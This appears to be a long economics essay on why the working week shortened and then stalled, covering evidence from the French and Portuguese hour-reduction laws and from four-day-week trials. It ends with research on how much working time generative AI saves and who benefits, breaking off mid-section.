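Whaples (1990), in *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919*, used data on 274 cities and 118 industries to estimate what caused the steep fall in hours around the First World War. He attributed about half of the fall to the economic boom, which raised real wages so that workers could afford to give up some earnings for more free time. The wartime fall in immigration explained about a fifth, because employers lost a group of workers who accepted long hours. The growth of unions explained about a seventh, and electrification and hours laws also contributed.

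Most economic historians agree with him about wages. In a survey, more than 80% accepted that growth and higher pay were the main reason hours fell before the Depression, and about two-thirds rejected the idea that unions were the main reason. State laws covered only about 12% of employees in 1920, and Whaples found that they had little measurable effect after he allowed for other influences. Legislators may have passed them only after hours had fallen.

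But besides raising pay, the boom made workers scarce, which strengthened unions. The federal government's wartime labour board also nearly always awarded the eight-hour day when hours were in dispute. The causes are hard to separate in the steel industry too. Blast-furnace workers worked about 84 hours a week and lost a major strike in 1919. In 1923 US Steel cut their twelve-hour day to eight hours, after much pressure from President Harding and at a time when immigration restrictions had made such workers harder to find.

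Hours also fell further than higher pay alone seems to explain. Huberman and Minns estimated that in the late nineteenth century a 10% rise in men's wages shortened the working week by about 1%. If wages, like productivity, rose to two and a half times their 1913 level by 1950, that response would have cut the American week from 58.3 hours to about 53. It actually fell to 42.4. The estimate leaves out any influence that affected all countries in the same year, so it may be too low, but it suggests that the Depression and the overtime law caused much of the fall.

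### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, and that people would need to work only three hours a day, or 15 hours a week. He was extending a trend that seemed well established. The American factory week shortened by an average of 3.4 hours a decade between 1890 and 1950. At that rate, it would have fallen from about 40 hours in 1950 to 15 in about 2024.

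Keynes was right about output. He predicted that living standards would rise to between four and eight times their 1930 level by 2030, and according to Stella, American output per person had reached 7.8 times that level by 2024. Stella argues that he was right about hours too, since 16 hours of work now produce what 40 did in 1973, but this is too generous. Keynes expected people to have the higher living standard and the 15-hour week together. If Americans cut a 40-hour week to 15 hours and output fell in proportion, output per person would be only about 2.9 times its 1930 level. They would need to work about 21 hours to reach the bottom of his range.

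Even that calculation assumes that productivity would have grown as fast if people had worked less. The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt doubts this. In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit* (2020), she argues that computers, satellites and the internet might never have spread so far if people had cut their hours after every advance.

She also quotes a 1980 plan by the French philosopher André Gorz, under which workers would take a third of each year's productivity gain as purchasing power and two-thirds as free time. With productivity growing at 5% a year, the week would have fallen from 40 hours to 20 by 2001. At 2% a year, closer to the American record, it would have fallen to about 31.

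How completely hours stopped falling depends on the data. In government surveys of American households, the average week barely changes after 1950. Employers' records show a fall from about 37 hours in 1966 to just over 32 in 1990, partly because they count each job separately, so a person with two part-time jobs appears as two workers with short weeks. According to Our World in Data, most further reductions in working time after 1940 came through holidays, leave and earlier retirement. The economist Robert Fogel estimated that Americans' lifetime hours of work, including commuting and chores, fell by a third between 1880 and 1995. But none of these reductions came close to using up the growth in productivity.

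### Goods instead of time

Perhaps most people preferred more money to more free time. Kellogg's, the cereal company, introduced a six-hour day during the Depression and returned to longer shifts in the Second World War. In 1946, 87% of its women workers and 71% of its men voted to go back to six hours. By 1957 most departments had switched to eight, and only about a quarter of the workforce, mostly women, still worked six. The last department gave up the six-hour shift in 1985. Workers told Hunnicutt that they needed the extra money for consumer goods and to keep up with the neighbours.

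An extra hour off is also worth less to someone who already has plenty of free time, so workers on 60-hour weeks had more reason to give up pay for rest than workers on 40. Evidence from the economist Dora Costa fits this explanation. In the 1890s, the best-paid American workers tended to have the shortest hours, but by the 1990s they had the longest, as one would expect if people had started to use higher wages mainly to buy things.

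The remark about the neighbours suggests that some of this demand came from the competition for status that FitzRoy and Jin describe. Huberman and Minns found that inequality lengthened the working week in the United States and Canada before 1913. They suggest that workers there put in long hours to imitate richer people, so competition for status may help to explain American hours. But in Britain, Belgium, Denmark and Italy, greater inequality went with shorter hours, and in France and Germany they found no relationship.

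### Competition and the cost of each employee

Nieswandt argues that workers' preferences hardly matter, because competition prevents firms from using labour savings to shorten the working day. In her example, 100 workers in a shoe factory make 2,000 pairs in an eight-hour day. Robots then halve the time each pair takes. The owner could keep everyone on full pay for a four-hour day, dismiss 50 workers, or keep everyone working eight hours and make 4,000 pairs. The last option is the most profitable as long as customers buy the shoes.

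A factory owned by its workers would face the same pressure. Once its rivals had robots, the price of shoes would fall, and a cooperative that paid a full day's wage for four hours would have twice its rivals' labour cost per pair. Every worker might prefer the shorter day, but no factory could adopt it alone. Nieswandt concludes that only a law binding all firms can turn higher productivity into shorter hours, and she credits strikes, unions and workers' parties with past reductions.

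This explains well why few firms offer a much shorter week at full pay, but it is less convincing as history. Nieswandt cites Whaples in support, but Whaples gives unions a fairly small share of the credit, and hours also fell in industries without unions. She also says that workers who halved their day would have to live on half their wage, which they could already do before the robots were introduced. This overlooks what happens to prices. If productivity doubles throughout the economy and competition halves prices while hourly pay stays the same, someone who works half as long can buy as much as before. Competition can therefore give workers the means to work less without a law, although a fall in the price of shoes alone would not be enough.

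Workers can make that choice only if employers offer shorter hours, and employers have a reason not to when some costs per worker stay the same however many hours each person works. If a firm pays $20 an hour plus $200 a week for each worker's health insurance, an hour of work costs it $25 when staff work 40 hours a week and $26.25 when they work 32. Benefits of all kinds grew from about 19% of the cost of employing an American in 1966 to 29% in 1994. The timing makes per-worker costs a plausible reason that hours stopped falling, and Whaples thinks such costs helped to end Kellogg's six-hour day.

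### Pay that lagged behind output

Workers cannot trade a productivity gain for shorter hours if it never reaches their pay. Between 1950 and 1973, output per hour in American business rose by 81%, and the hourly pay of private-sector workers below management rose by 66% after inflation. From 1973 to 2024, output per hour rose by 150% but that pay rose by only 19% after inflation, according to Stella. An ordinary worker would now need to work about 34 hours to buy what 40 hours' pay bought in 1973, although 16 hours of work now produce as much as 40 did then.

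Stella attributes about a fifth of the gap between 16 and 34 hours to owners' larger share of income, and about two-fifths to faster pay rises for the highest-paid workers. The rest comes from benefits and from differences in how statisticians measure prices and pay. The Economic Policy Institute figures that support Sanders's bill show a smaller gap, but they are not directly comparable because this calculation covers only wages and leaves out housing costs.

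The gap between pay and output growth can explain only part of the stall, because hours stopped falling about two decades before the gap opened. Between 1950 and 1973, pay grew nearly as fast as output, yet annual hours per worker fell by only 3%. Most of the gain in those years reached workers, and they or their employers used it for more goods rather than shorter hours. Since 1973, much less has reached them. A four-day week at full pay would therefore require employers to give ordinary workers a larger share of new gains than they have received in the past fifty years.

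### Europe and the long-run trend

European workers also had growing incomes and competitive employers, but their hours kept falling. In 1950 Germans worked 2,372 hours a year and Americans 2,008. By 2000 Germans worked 1,463 and Americans 1,878. Germans had 42.5 days of paid leave and public holidays that year, compared with 20 in the United States, and this difference accounts for 45% of the gap in annual hours.

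The economist Edward Prescott attributed Europeans' shorter hours to high taxes, which reduce the reward for work. Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote gave more weight to unions and labour regulation. Huberman and Minns agree that unions shortened the week after 1970, but they trace the difference between American and European hours back much further. In 1910, when income in the United States reached about $5,000 a person, Americans worked 30% longer than the French did in 1950, when France reached the same income. Huberman and Minns suggest this was partly because Americans lived closer to their workplaces, which made commuting cheaper.

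Huberman and Minns warn that a policy that shortens hours in Europe might not do so elsewhere. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's history to dispute their case against government action. Huberman and Minns's own results also suggest that politics may have affected hours. In Europe before 1913, hours tended to be shorter where more men voted. They estimate that the Dutch week would have been about two hours shorter in 1880 if turnout had matched France's, although the link between turnout and hours is statistically weak.

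Over a longer period, the American stall is unusual. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours worked fall by a little under 0.5% a year across countries, or by about half over 150 years. A higher wage means people give up more pay for each hour off, which encourages them to work more, but it also makes them richer, so they can afford more time off. Boppart and Krusell show that hours fall steadily if the second effect is slightly stronger. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016), in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, find a similar pattern across countries today, with adults in poor countries working much longer hours than those in rich ones.

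This trend gives some support to people who expect AI to shorten the week, but it is slow. If hours fall by 0.45% a year, a 40-hour week will take about 50 years to reach 32 hours. If productivity grows by 2% a year over that period, it will rise by about 170% in total. A 25% rise would be enough to keep output constant with the shorter week, so people would be taking most of the gain as goods.

The five-day week shows that hours can fall a long way while real pay rises, but it doesn't show that this happens on its own. Americans got their second day off with the help of a wartime labour shortage, mass unemployment and a federal overtime law. Germans got much of their extra time off as paid leave, which European governments required employers to provide. If AI raises productivity quickly, a four-day week within a decade or two would probably need similar pressure from workers or the law.

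## Laws and company trials that shortened the working week

A law or sector-wide agreement shortens the week even in firms that would not have chosen it, whereas company trials include only firms that wanted to take part. The laws that economists have studied most closely cut the week by one to four hours, less than the eight that a four-day week requires. But most of them left monthly pay unchanged, so employers had to pay more for each hour, as they would under a four-day week at full pay.

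Economists estimate the effect of a law that shortens the working week by comparing the firms or workers it affected with others it affected less or later. If jobs grow by 3% in the first group and 5% in the second, the estimated effect is a reduction in job growth of 2 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have grown equally without the law, and many disagreements about these laws are about whether that is true.

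### France's one-hour cut in 1982

In February 1982 France's new socialist government cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39. More than 90% of workers kept their monthly pay, so their hourly pay rose by about 2.6%. *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39* (Crépon and Kramarz, 2000) compared people who had worked exactly 40 hours in March 1981 with people who had already worked 36 to 39. By 1982, the 40-hour workers were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely than the others to have lost their jobs.

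Minimum-wage workers lost their jobs most often. The minimum wage had already gone up by 5% in July 1981, and with the shorter week, an hour of their work cost employers 7.5% more within a year. Employers also had to keep the monthly pay of existing minimum-wage staff but could pay new recruits for only 39 hours, about 100 francs ($20) a month less. This gave firms a reason to replace existing staff with new recruits, so the number of people who lost their jobs overstates the number of jobs that disappeared. Crépon and Kramarz estimated that, for low-paid workers, extra job losses of about 8% corresponded to roughly 2% fewer jobs. They did not measure productivity.

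### How France planned to pay for 35 hours

France went much further in 1998, when unemployment was 11.5%. The government announced a cut from 39 hours to 35, to take effect in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Employers could still ask for longer weeks if they paid overtime.

The government's economic advisers knew that work-sharing could fail if it made labour more expensive. According to Askenazy (2013), in *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*, they designed the reform so that the labour cost of each unit of output would hardly rise:

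| Step in the plan | Remaining rise in labour cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Pay for 39 hours, work for 35 | 11.4% |
| Output per hour rises and recovers a third of this | 7.6% |
| The government cuts payroll taxes | 4.6% |
| Unions accept pay freezes, and new recruits earn less | close to zero |

The payroll tax cuts were largest for workers near the minimum wage. At first, firms received them only if they cut hours early and hired more people. A typical deal required a firm to cut hours by 10% and increase staff by 6%, and it reduced the cost of a minimum-wage worker by about 8%. In 2000 a second law made the tax cuts permanent and dropped the strict hiring conditions.

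Workers also paid for part of the reform. Most agreements held down pay, and the monthly wage bill grew by one percentage point less in firms that adopted the 35-hour week than in similar firms. Employers could average hours over a year, so staff might work 25 hours one week and 45 another without overtime pay, as long as the year's total did not exceed 1,600 hours. Some people who had relied on overtime lost as much as 30% of their monthly pay.

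Many workers gained less free time than the law seemed to provide. Supermarkets, for example, stopped counting cashiers' breaks of three minutes an hour as working time. A cashier's official week fell from 39 hours to 35, but her time at the shop fell by only two and a quarter hours. Her productivity would also have appeared to rise, because she had spent about 37 of her 39 paid hours at the till and now spent all 35 there. She therefore served about 5% more customers per paid hour without working any faster.

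Askenazy estimates that working hours across the private sector actually fell by 5–6%, or about two hours a week. Public hospitals introduced the 35-hour week without hiring enough staff to cover the lost hours. By the end of 2007, their staff had accumulated 3.5 million days of leave they had been unable to take, and the state had put off paying for 23 million hours of overtime.

### Whether the 35-hour week created jobs

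Early French studies compared firms that adopted the 35-hour week with similar firms that did not. They found 6% to 9% more jobs in firms that switched under the first law, and about 3% more in firms that switched later or without the early incentives. Government researchers used such estimates to calculate that the reform had created 300,000 to 350,000 jobs by 2002. These estimates may be too high, because firms that already planned to hire had the most to gain from a subsidy that required hiring. The researchers tried to allow for this by matching similar firms, but they could not observe every firm's plans.

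*Are the French Happy with the 35-Hours Workweek?* (Estevão and Sá, 2006) compared employees of large firms, which had to adopt the 35-hour week first, with employees of small ones. Hourly pay rose in the large firms, which kept monthly income steady. Those firms replaced some staff with previously unemployed people who cost less to employ, and total employment did not change significantly. More of their employees took second jobs or moved to small firms, perhaps because they wanted longer hours. The published version, *The 35-hour workweek in France* (2008), again found that the law had increased staff turnover but not employment.

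Askenazy objects that the comparison assumes that every large firm switched in 2000 and every small firm waited, when many firms did not follow this pattern. Misclassifying them would make any effect on jobs, good or bad, look smaller than it was.

Chemin and Wasmer compared Alsace-Moselle with the rest of France. The region belonged to Germany from 1871 to 1918 and still has two more public holidays, which employers there counted towards the cut in hours. Working time therefore fell less in Alsace-Moselle, but employment developed much as it did elsewhere. If shorter hours created many jobs, employment in the region should have fallen behind. But the two holidays amount to only about 16 hours a year, while a cut of four hours a week amounts to about 180. Even if the reform had raised employment by 5% in the rest of France, the expected gap would have been less than half a percentage point,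 which is hard to detect.

### What the tax cuts concealed

*The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) uses payroll and tax records to study the reform. It compares firms that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997, which had to switch in 2000, with firms that had 10 to 18 and could wait until 2002. Some of the larger firms never switched, and some smaller ones switched early to get the tax cuts. Even so, the average week fell by about two hours more in the larger firms.

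Total hours in those firms fell by 6%, while the number of jobs stayed the same. Value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials and services, fell by only 1%.

To separate the effects of the shorter week from those of the tax cuts, Carry and colleagues relied on two differences between firms. Firms with many full-time employees had more hours to cut, and firms with many low-paid employees received more tax relief. They estimate that without the tax cuts, the firms would have lost 4% of their jobs, 9.5% of their hours and 1.6% of their value added. The tax cuts cost the government 63% of a year's gross wage for each job saved.

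This result helps to reconcile the earlier studies. Firms that received generous subsidies did create or keep jobs, while the shorter week itself destroyed them. The result also raises the likely cost of the reform. French ministries had estimated a net cost of at most €1.5 billion in 2002, after allowing for the extra tax from new jobs. If the whole package created no jobs on balance, the government never collected that extra tax. The subsidies would have reached €16 billion a year, about 1% of national output, if every firm had switched to the shorter week.

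According to *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (Roussille, Carry and colleagues, 2026), the losses fell mostly on lower-skilled workers, who as a group lost both jobs and earnings. Firms hired enough extra managers and professionals to make up for the shorter hours of those already in these jobs, and the group's earnings did not change.

To keep output the same after a 6% cut in hours, output per hour must rise by 6.4%. Value added per hour rose by about 5%, so firms made up most, but not all, of the lost output. Some of that rise came from spreading the same equipment over fewer hours and from employing fewer lower-skilled people. After allowing for both, Carry and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose by about 2%.

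Hourly pay for full-time staff who stayed in these firms rose by about 4%, so the gain in efficiency covered roughly half of the increase. The tax cuts offset about 60% of the rise in average hourly pay across the firms. An earlier study by Crépon, Leclair and Roux found that efficiency fell by 3.7% in firms that adopted the 35-hour week, but it compared firms that chose to switch with firms that did not.

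### Portugal without a subsidy

In 1996 a new Portuguese government decided to cut the standard week from 44 hours to 42 in 1997 and to 40 in 1998. It gave employers no subsidy, and monthly salaries did not fall. A worker who went from 44 hours to 40 therefore earned 10% more an hour.

*Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Lopes and Tondini, 2022) compared firms that still had long hours with firms where collective agreements had already shortened the week. In the more affected firms, those with long hours, total hours fell but sales held up. Employment fell by less than 1%, which could be due to chance. Sales per hour rose about as much as hours fell, but part of this gain came from prices, which had risen faster in the more affected industries. After adjusting for prices, output had fallen and the gain in sales per hour was a quarter smaller.

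Suppose a firm cuts its working week from 44 hours to 40 and its sales per hour rise by 10%, so its total sales stay the same. If a quarter of that rise comes from higher prices, the firm charges 2.5% more and produces about 2.4% less. Its workers take home the same pay, but they pay 2.5% more for goods from firms like their own. The price data covered whole industries and may have missed part of the price increase.

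In the paper's 2023 version, Asai, Lopes and Tondini revised the result on jobs. Firms that still had long hours in 1996 had been growing faster than other firms before the law, which could have hidden its effects. With a new comparison, they found a moderate fall in employment and output. Output per hour still rose, but not enough to make up for the lost hours.

That earlier growth may also explain why Raposo and van Ours reached the opposite conclusion. They compared each industry in each region and found that employment grew faster where the law affected more workers. Workers whose own hours fell became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but those the law affected only indirectly became more likely to.

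### Germany, Quebec, South Korea and the European comparison

West German unions negotiated shorter weeks one industry at a time from the mid-1980s, so the economist Jennifer Hunt could compare industries that cut their hours by different amounts. Hourly pay rose enough to keep monthly earnings level. Industries with shorter hours lost jobs relative to the others, and Hunt found no sign that the policy had reduced unemployment.

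Higher hourly pay may not be the only reason work-sharing creates fewer jobs than hoped. When Quebec cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40, workers' pay fell along with their hours, so employers could in principle have hired more people at no extra cost. A study by Skuterud, cited by Asai and colleagues, nevertheless found no gain in employment. The fixed cost of each extra employee may partly explain this.

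South Korea also moved from a 44-hour week to a 40-hour one, under a 2003 law that kept pay unchanged and offered no payroll tax cuts. Large employers had to switch first and the smallest ones several years later. Wooram Park and Yoonsoo Park used these dates to compare manufacturing plants, and found that output per worker rose by about 1.5% after the switch, whereas output fell in France and Portugal. Koreans worked some of the longest hours in the rich world, which may explain the difference. Studies of munitions workers, paramedics and call-centre staff have found that output rises in step with hours up to a point and more slowly beyond it, so cutting hours from a very long week should reduce output only a little.

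One country's result can depend on its economy at the time, so Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022) studied five national reforms together in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*. The reforms took place in Portugal, Italy, France, Belgium and Slovenia between 1995 and 2007. The researchers used data on 32 industries in 23 countries to compare industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where few did.

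Hours fell in the more affected industries, but employment did not rise. Hourly pay and value added per hour seemed to increase, though neither rise was statistically clear. Batut and colleagues left out health and education, where output is hard to measure. They compared industries within the same country, so they could not detect effects on the whole economy.

| Reform | Who was compared | Jobs | Monthly pay | Hourly pay | Output per hour |
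|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France 1982, 40 to 39 hours | Workers on 40 hours and on 36–39 | More people lost jobs; net effect unclear | Same for over 90% | Up about 2.6% | Not measured |
| France 2000, 39 to 35 | Firms with 22–48 and 10–18 staff | No change; down 4% without tax cuts | Largely kept, with slower rises | Up about 4% for full-time staff | Up about 5% |
| West Germany, from the 1980s | Industries with larger and smaller cuts | Down | About the same | Up in line with the cut | Not measured |
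| Portugal 1996, 44 to 40 | Firms with longer and shorter weeks | Down moderately | Same | Up in line with the cut | Up, but less than needed |
| Five European reforms | More and less affected industries | No rise | Mostly the same | Up, but not clearly | Up, but not clearly |

On this evidence, a compulsory cut in hours makes people more productive, but not by enough to cover its full cost. In France taxpayers covered much of the remaining cost, and in Portugal customers and some workers did. But the job losses were modest, and most of the people affected kept their monthly pay and gained free time. The laws also took effect without any sudden improvement in technology. A country that already had a large productivity gain to share would have less of the cost left to cover.

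### Trials in which firms volunteered

Company trials usually follow a formula that the campaign group 4 Day Week Global calls 100:80:100, meaning full pay for 80% of the time in return for full output. *How AI can support the four-day work week* (Warwick, 2025), an article for the World Economic Forum, reports that 92% of companies in the group's trials kept the policy.

Iceland's trials came earlier and involved the public sector. Between 2015 and 2021, more than 2,500 people, over 1% of the country's workforce, moved from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 at the same pay. They worked in offices, nurseries, social services and hospitals. The organisers compared some of these workplaces with similar ones that kept their old hours. Autonomy and Alda, two organisations that support shorter hours, reported in 2021 that most workplaces had maintained or improved their services and that staff felt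 less stressed.

News reports often described Iceland's trials as a four-day week, but they cut hours by only about half as much as a four-day week would. By 2021, 86% of Icelandic workers had gained shorter hours or the right to negotiate them. The new contracts typically shortened the week by 35 minutes in the private sector and 65 minutes in the public sector. The government also had to pay for extra health-care staff, because hospital wards need nurses at all hours.

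The British trial of a shorter working week ran from June to December 2022, with 61 companies and about 2,900 workers. By the end, 71% of employees reported less burnout, 39% reported less stress, and 56 of the companies chose to continue. At least 54 still had the policy a year later. Companies risk their own money when they extend such a policy, so their decisions to keep it are better evidence than survey answers.

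Even in these companies, average hours fell only from 38 a week to 34, a cut of about 10%, which is half of what the formula implies. To keep total output the same, output per hour would have to rise by about 12% instead of 25%. Some people worked on their day off, and some companies gave less than a full day.

Revenue rose by an average of 1.4% during the trial at the 23 companies that supplied usable figures. British consumer prices were then about 10% higher than a year before, so companies that raised their own prices may have sold slightly less than at the start. The organisers also reported that revenue was 35% higher than in a comparable earlier period, but many businesses were still recovering from the pandemic during that earlier period. The trial had no comparison group of similar companies on a five-day week.

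In the largest study of well-being, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Fan and co-authors followed 2,896 employees in trials at 141 organisations in six countries for six months, and compared them with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. Trial participants worked about five hours a week less. Their burnout fell, and their job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved, while the comparison group did not show this pattern. People whose own hours fell most tended to improve most. Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, reports that better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do their work accounted for much of the gain.

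The study included British companies from such trials, so its evidence is not fully independent of the British results. Other research supports the conclusion about well-being. *Working less for more* (Hanbury, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of the social effects of shorter hours and found well-supported benefits for health, well-being and family life. Among 14 studies of economic effects, the review found small gains in employment and no clear effect on productivity.

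### Why the trials look better than the laws

In a column for CEPR, a European network of economists, Batut, Garnero and Tondini warn that experiments in which companies choose to take part may not provide the evidence needed to estimate the effects of a general cut in working hours. Managers who expect a four-day week to cause chaos don't sign up for a trial. Suppose only one firm in ten could do its work in four days, and only those firms volunteered. Every trial would succeed, but a law that covered all firms would cause trouble in nine out of ten. Fan's comparison group does not remove this problem, because nobody assigned the companies at random.

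The employees also knew what the trial was for, so anyone who wanted to keep Fridays off had a reason to report feeling well and getting everything done. The health results could still be right, since an extra day of rest probably has some benefit. This incentive matters more when staff or managers rate their own productivity.

Revenue is harder to exaggerate, but it isn't the same as output. A software company whose customers pay by annual subscription will receive almost the same revenue for six months even if its staff stop improving the product. Microsoft Japan's well-known 40% productivity gain has a similar weakness. The company closed its offices on Fridays in August 2019 and compared sales per employee with the previous August, but one month's sales can depend on when a few large customers sign their contracts.

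South Cambridgeshire District Council in England has firmer figures, because councils routinely record how much work they do and how long it takes. It moved its staff to a four-day week at full pay from January 2023. University researchers checked 24 measures, such as how quickly the council answered calls and decided planning applications. With the pandemic years excluded, 22 had improved or stayed about the same. The council did worse at collecting rent and re-letting empty homes. It also found it easier to fill vacancies, so some of the improvement may have come from having more permanent staff.

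An employer that offers Fridays off when its rivals do not will find it easier to recruit. The social media company Buffer reported an 88% rise in job applications, according to Warwick. In the British trial, the number of staff leaving fell by 57%. The savings from easier recruitment and lower turnover can help pay for the shorter week, but some would disappear if a law made every employer offer it, because no firm would then have this advantage over its rivals.

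Most of the British companies were small, and many were charities or worked in marketing or professional services. Few factories or hospitals took part. Offices can save time by cancelling unnecessary meetings, but a production line already running at full speed makes less when it runs for fewer hours, and a nurse cannot watch a patient in four-fifths of the time. The backlog of untaken leave in French hospitals is a better guide to what happens in such workplaces when hours are cut without funding for extra staff.

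Some companies that voluntarily shortened the working week also abandoned the change. Warwick reports that the British web-hosting firm Krystal ended its trial after customer requests piled up, and that Bolt reversed its policy.

### Technology or fewer meetings

The trials' gains came mainly from reorganising work. Microsoft Japan halved the length of its meetings. The British companies spent two months preparing with coaches and other firms, then held fewer and shorter meetings and set aside uninterrupted time. Generative AI cannot explain the British results, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the trial's last weeks.

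These savings are real, but a company can make each of them only once. If it drops five hours of pointless meetings to give its staff Friday off, it cannot drop the same meetings again to free up Thursday. Still, the workers receive a productivity gain as time off, just as they would if the gain came from a machine.

Sometimes the gain comes from working harder. In France, about half of the people who moved to 35 hours said their lives had improved, a third noticed no difference and a seventh said things had got worse. Askenazy reports that managers valued their extra days of leave, while many manual and office workers had to accept less predictable schedules, and unskilled women in particular felt under more pressure. If a shorter week removes the pauses that made a long one bearable, workers spend some of their new free time recovering. About half of the French workers in one survey said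 they used the time simply to rest.

A new European project, Four4All, may help show which workplaces can shorten their hours without such costs. It is led by the University of Salford, has €3.4 million in European Union funding, and has data on about 390 small and medium-sized firms and 12,000 workers. According to Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?* (2026), the researchers will study failed experiments as well as successful ones, and a multinational manufacturer as well as the offices that dominate earlier trials. They also plan the first systematic study of how shorter hours affect safety at work. Most existing data still comes from firms that volunteered, so the failed experiments and the manufacturer may be more informative than the large sample.

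## What happens to the working time that AI saves

Generative AI arrived too late to shorten the week in the British trial. By spring 2026, about 39% of American workers used it for work in a given week, up from 28% in summer 2024. Most evidence on the time it saves is self-reported. Payroll records and time diaries measure pay and hours more directly, so they help show who benefits.

### Fifty-two minutes a week

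The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a quarterly online survey of working-age Americans. People who used generative AI for work in the previous week say how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, choosing from a range of answers from less than one hour to more than four. Non-users are counted as saving no time. In the second quarter of 2026 the saving came to 2.17% of all working hours, up from 1.41% at the end of 2024, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

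The average saving across all workers, 2.17% of working time, is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. A four-day week would require saving eight hours, about nine times as much. Workers who use AI save more than this average, and the companies that sell it report still larger savings. OpenAI says its business users save up to 60 minutes a day (Fortune, 2026).

| | Time saved in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|
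| All US workers, end of 2024 | 34 minutes |
| All US workers, spring 2026 | 52 minutes |
| US workers who used AI that week, spring 2026 | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| OpenAI's figure for business users | up to 5 hours |
| Needed for a four-day week | 8 hours |

(The third row assumes that AI users work as many hours as everyone else.)

It is hard to tell from the trend when AI might save enough time for a four-day week. The saving will reach a fifth of working hours in about 35 years if it keeps growing by half a percentage point a year, but in about eight years if it keeps growing by a third each year. Both assumptions fit the six quarters of growth so far.

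The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* warns that these measurements are approximate because people estimate their own time savings. They may exaggerate, but the survey could also miss part of the gain, because its top bracket groups someone who saves five hours with someone who saves fifteen.

The saving is also unevenly spread. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but some people use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work. If an employer wanted to turn the saving into a shorter week for everyone, some staff could therefore finish early and others could not.

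### Pay and hours in Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about how they used AI, then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, marketing, law and teaching.

Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By December 2024, neither their pay nor their recorded hours had changed noticeably compared with non-users', and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gain in pay. Among users, 97.7% said AI had not affected their earnings.

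An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated an average time saving of 3%. If pay had risen by the full 3%, the increase would probably have shown up in the newer estimates, but a rise of up to 2%, or two-thirds of the saving, could have gone undetected. The result for people who save more than an hour a day is stronger evidence, because an hour is 12.5% of an eight-hour day.

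Most users put the time back into work. About 85% spent some of it on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. AI created some of the extra work. Of the new AI-related tasks that people described, 35% involved checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, a tenth reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

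Humlum and Vestergaard consider several reasons why pay did not rise. Employers may not reward workers for using a tool the firm did not invest in, workers may accept easier or more enjoyable work instead of a rise, and some may overestimate how much time they save. Rigid pay scales cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found no effect among software developers, who negotiate their pay individually.

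Employers may also be unaware of part of the saving, in which case they cannot share it out. Among workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% had still used them at work. This may help explain how 39% of American workers could be using AI when, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Fortune reported in April, fewer than 19% of workplaces had adopted it.

The people who did earn more had usually switched occupations. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who switched than for other Danish workers. These users were too few to raise the average, and many people get a rise when they change jobs, with or without AI.

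These records end in 2024, before many of the most capable AI systems existed. They also cover only the hours that employers recorded, so they can miss unpaid overtime and time off that employers didn't notice.

### Fewer new recruits

More recent Danish records suggest that some firms have used AI to manage with fewer people. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, followed the monthly wage payments of firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that had adopted AI had fallen behind that trend by 11% more than at firms that had not.

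The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than dismissing anyone. Employment was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI (those whose tasks it can help with or take over), compared with 7% in other occupations. There was no effect on wages.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but their data ended a year before the central bank's, and the central bank's estimate nearly doubled over time. The two studies also define adoption differently, since a workplace can encourage chatbots without changing how it operates. One weakness of the central bank's method is that a small firm that was growing unusually fast when it adopted AI might have slowed down anyway.

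If the central bank's economists are right, these small firms have behaved much like the owner in the toy economy who needed 20 fewer people, except that they left posts unfilled. Existing staff kept their jobs and pay but gained no free time, and people who might have been hired were not. The saved wages went to the owners, to customers through lower prices, or towards the cost of the AI. These firms are still too small to affect total employment in Denmark.

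Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo thinks that in the United States AI is instead holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*. Neither Danish study found that AI lowered wages. But Lichtenberg suggests that lower pay could explain the sabotage, and workers who expect no share of the gain do have little reason to help their employer achieve it.

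### Longer and more intense days

Some researchers find that AI lengthens the working day. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses diaries from an American government survey in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. Such diaries measure working time more directly than questions about how much people usually work. They do not record AI use, so the researchers scored each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents.

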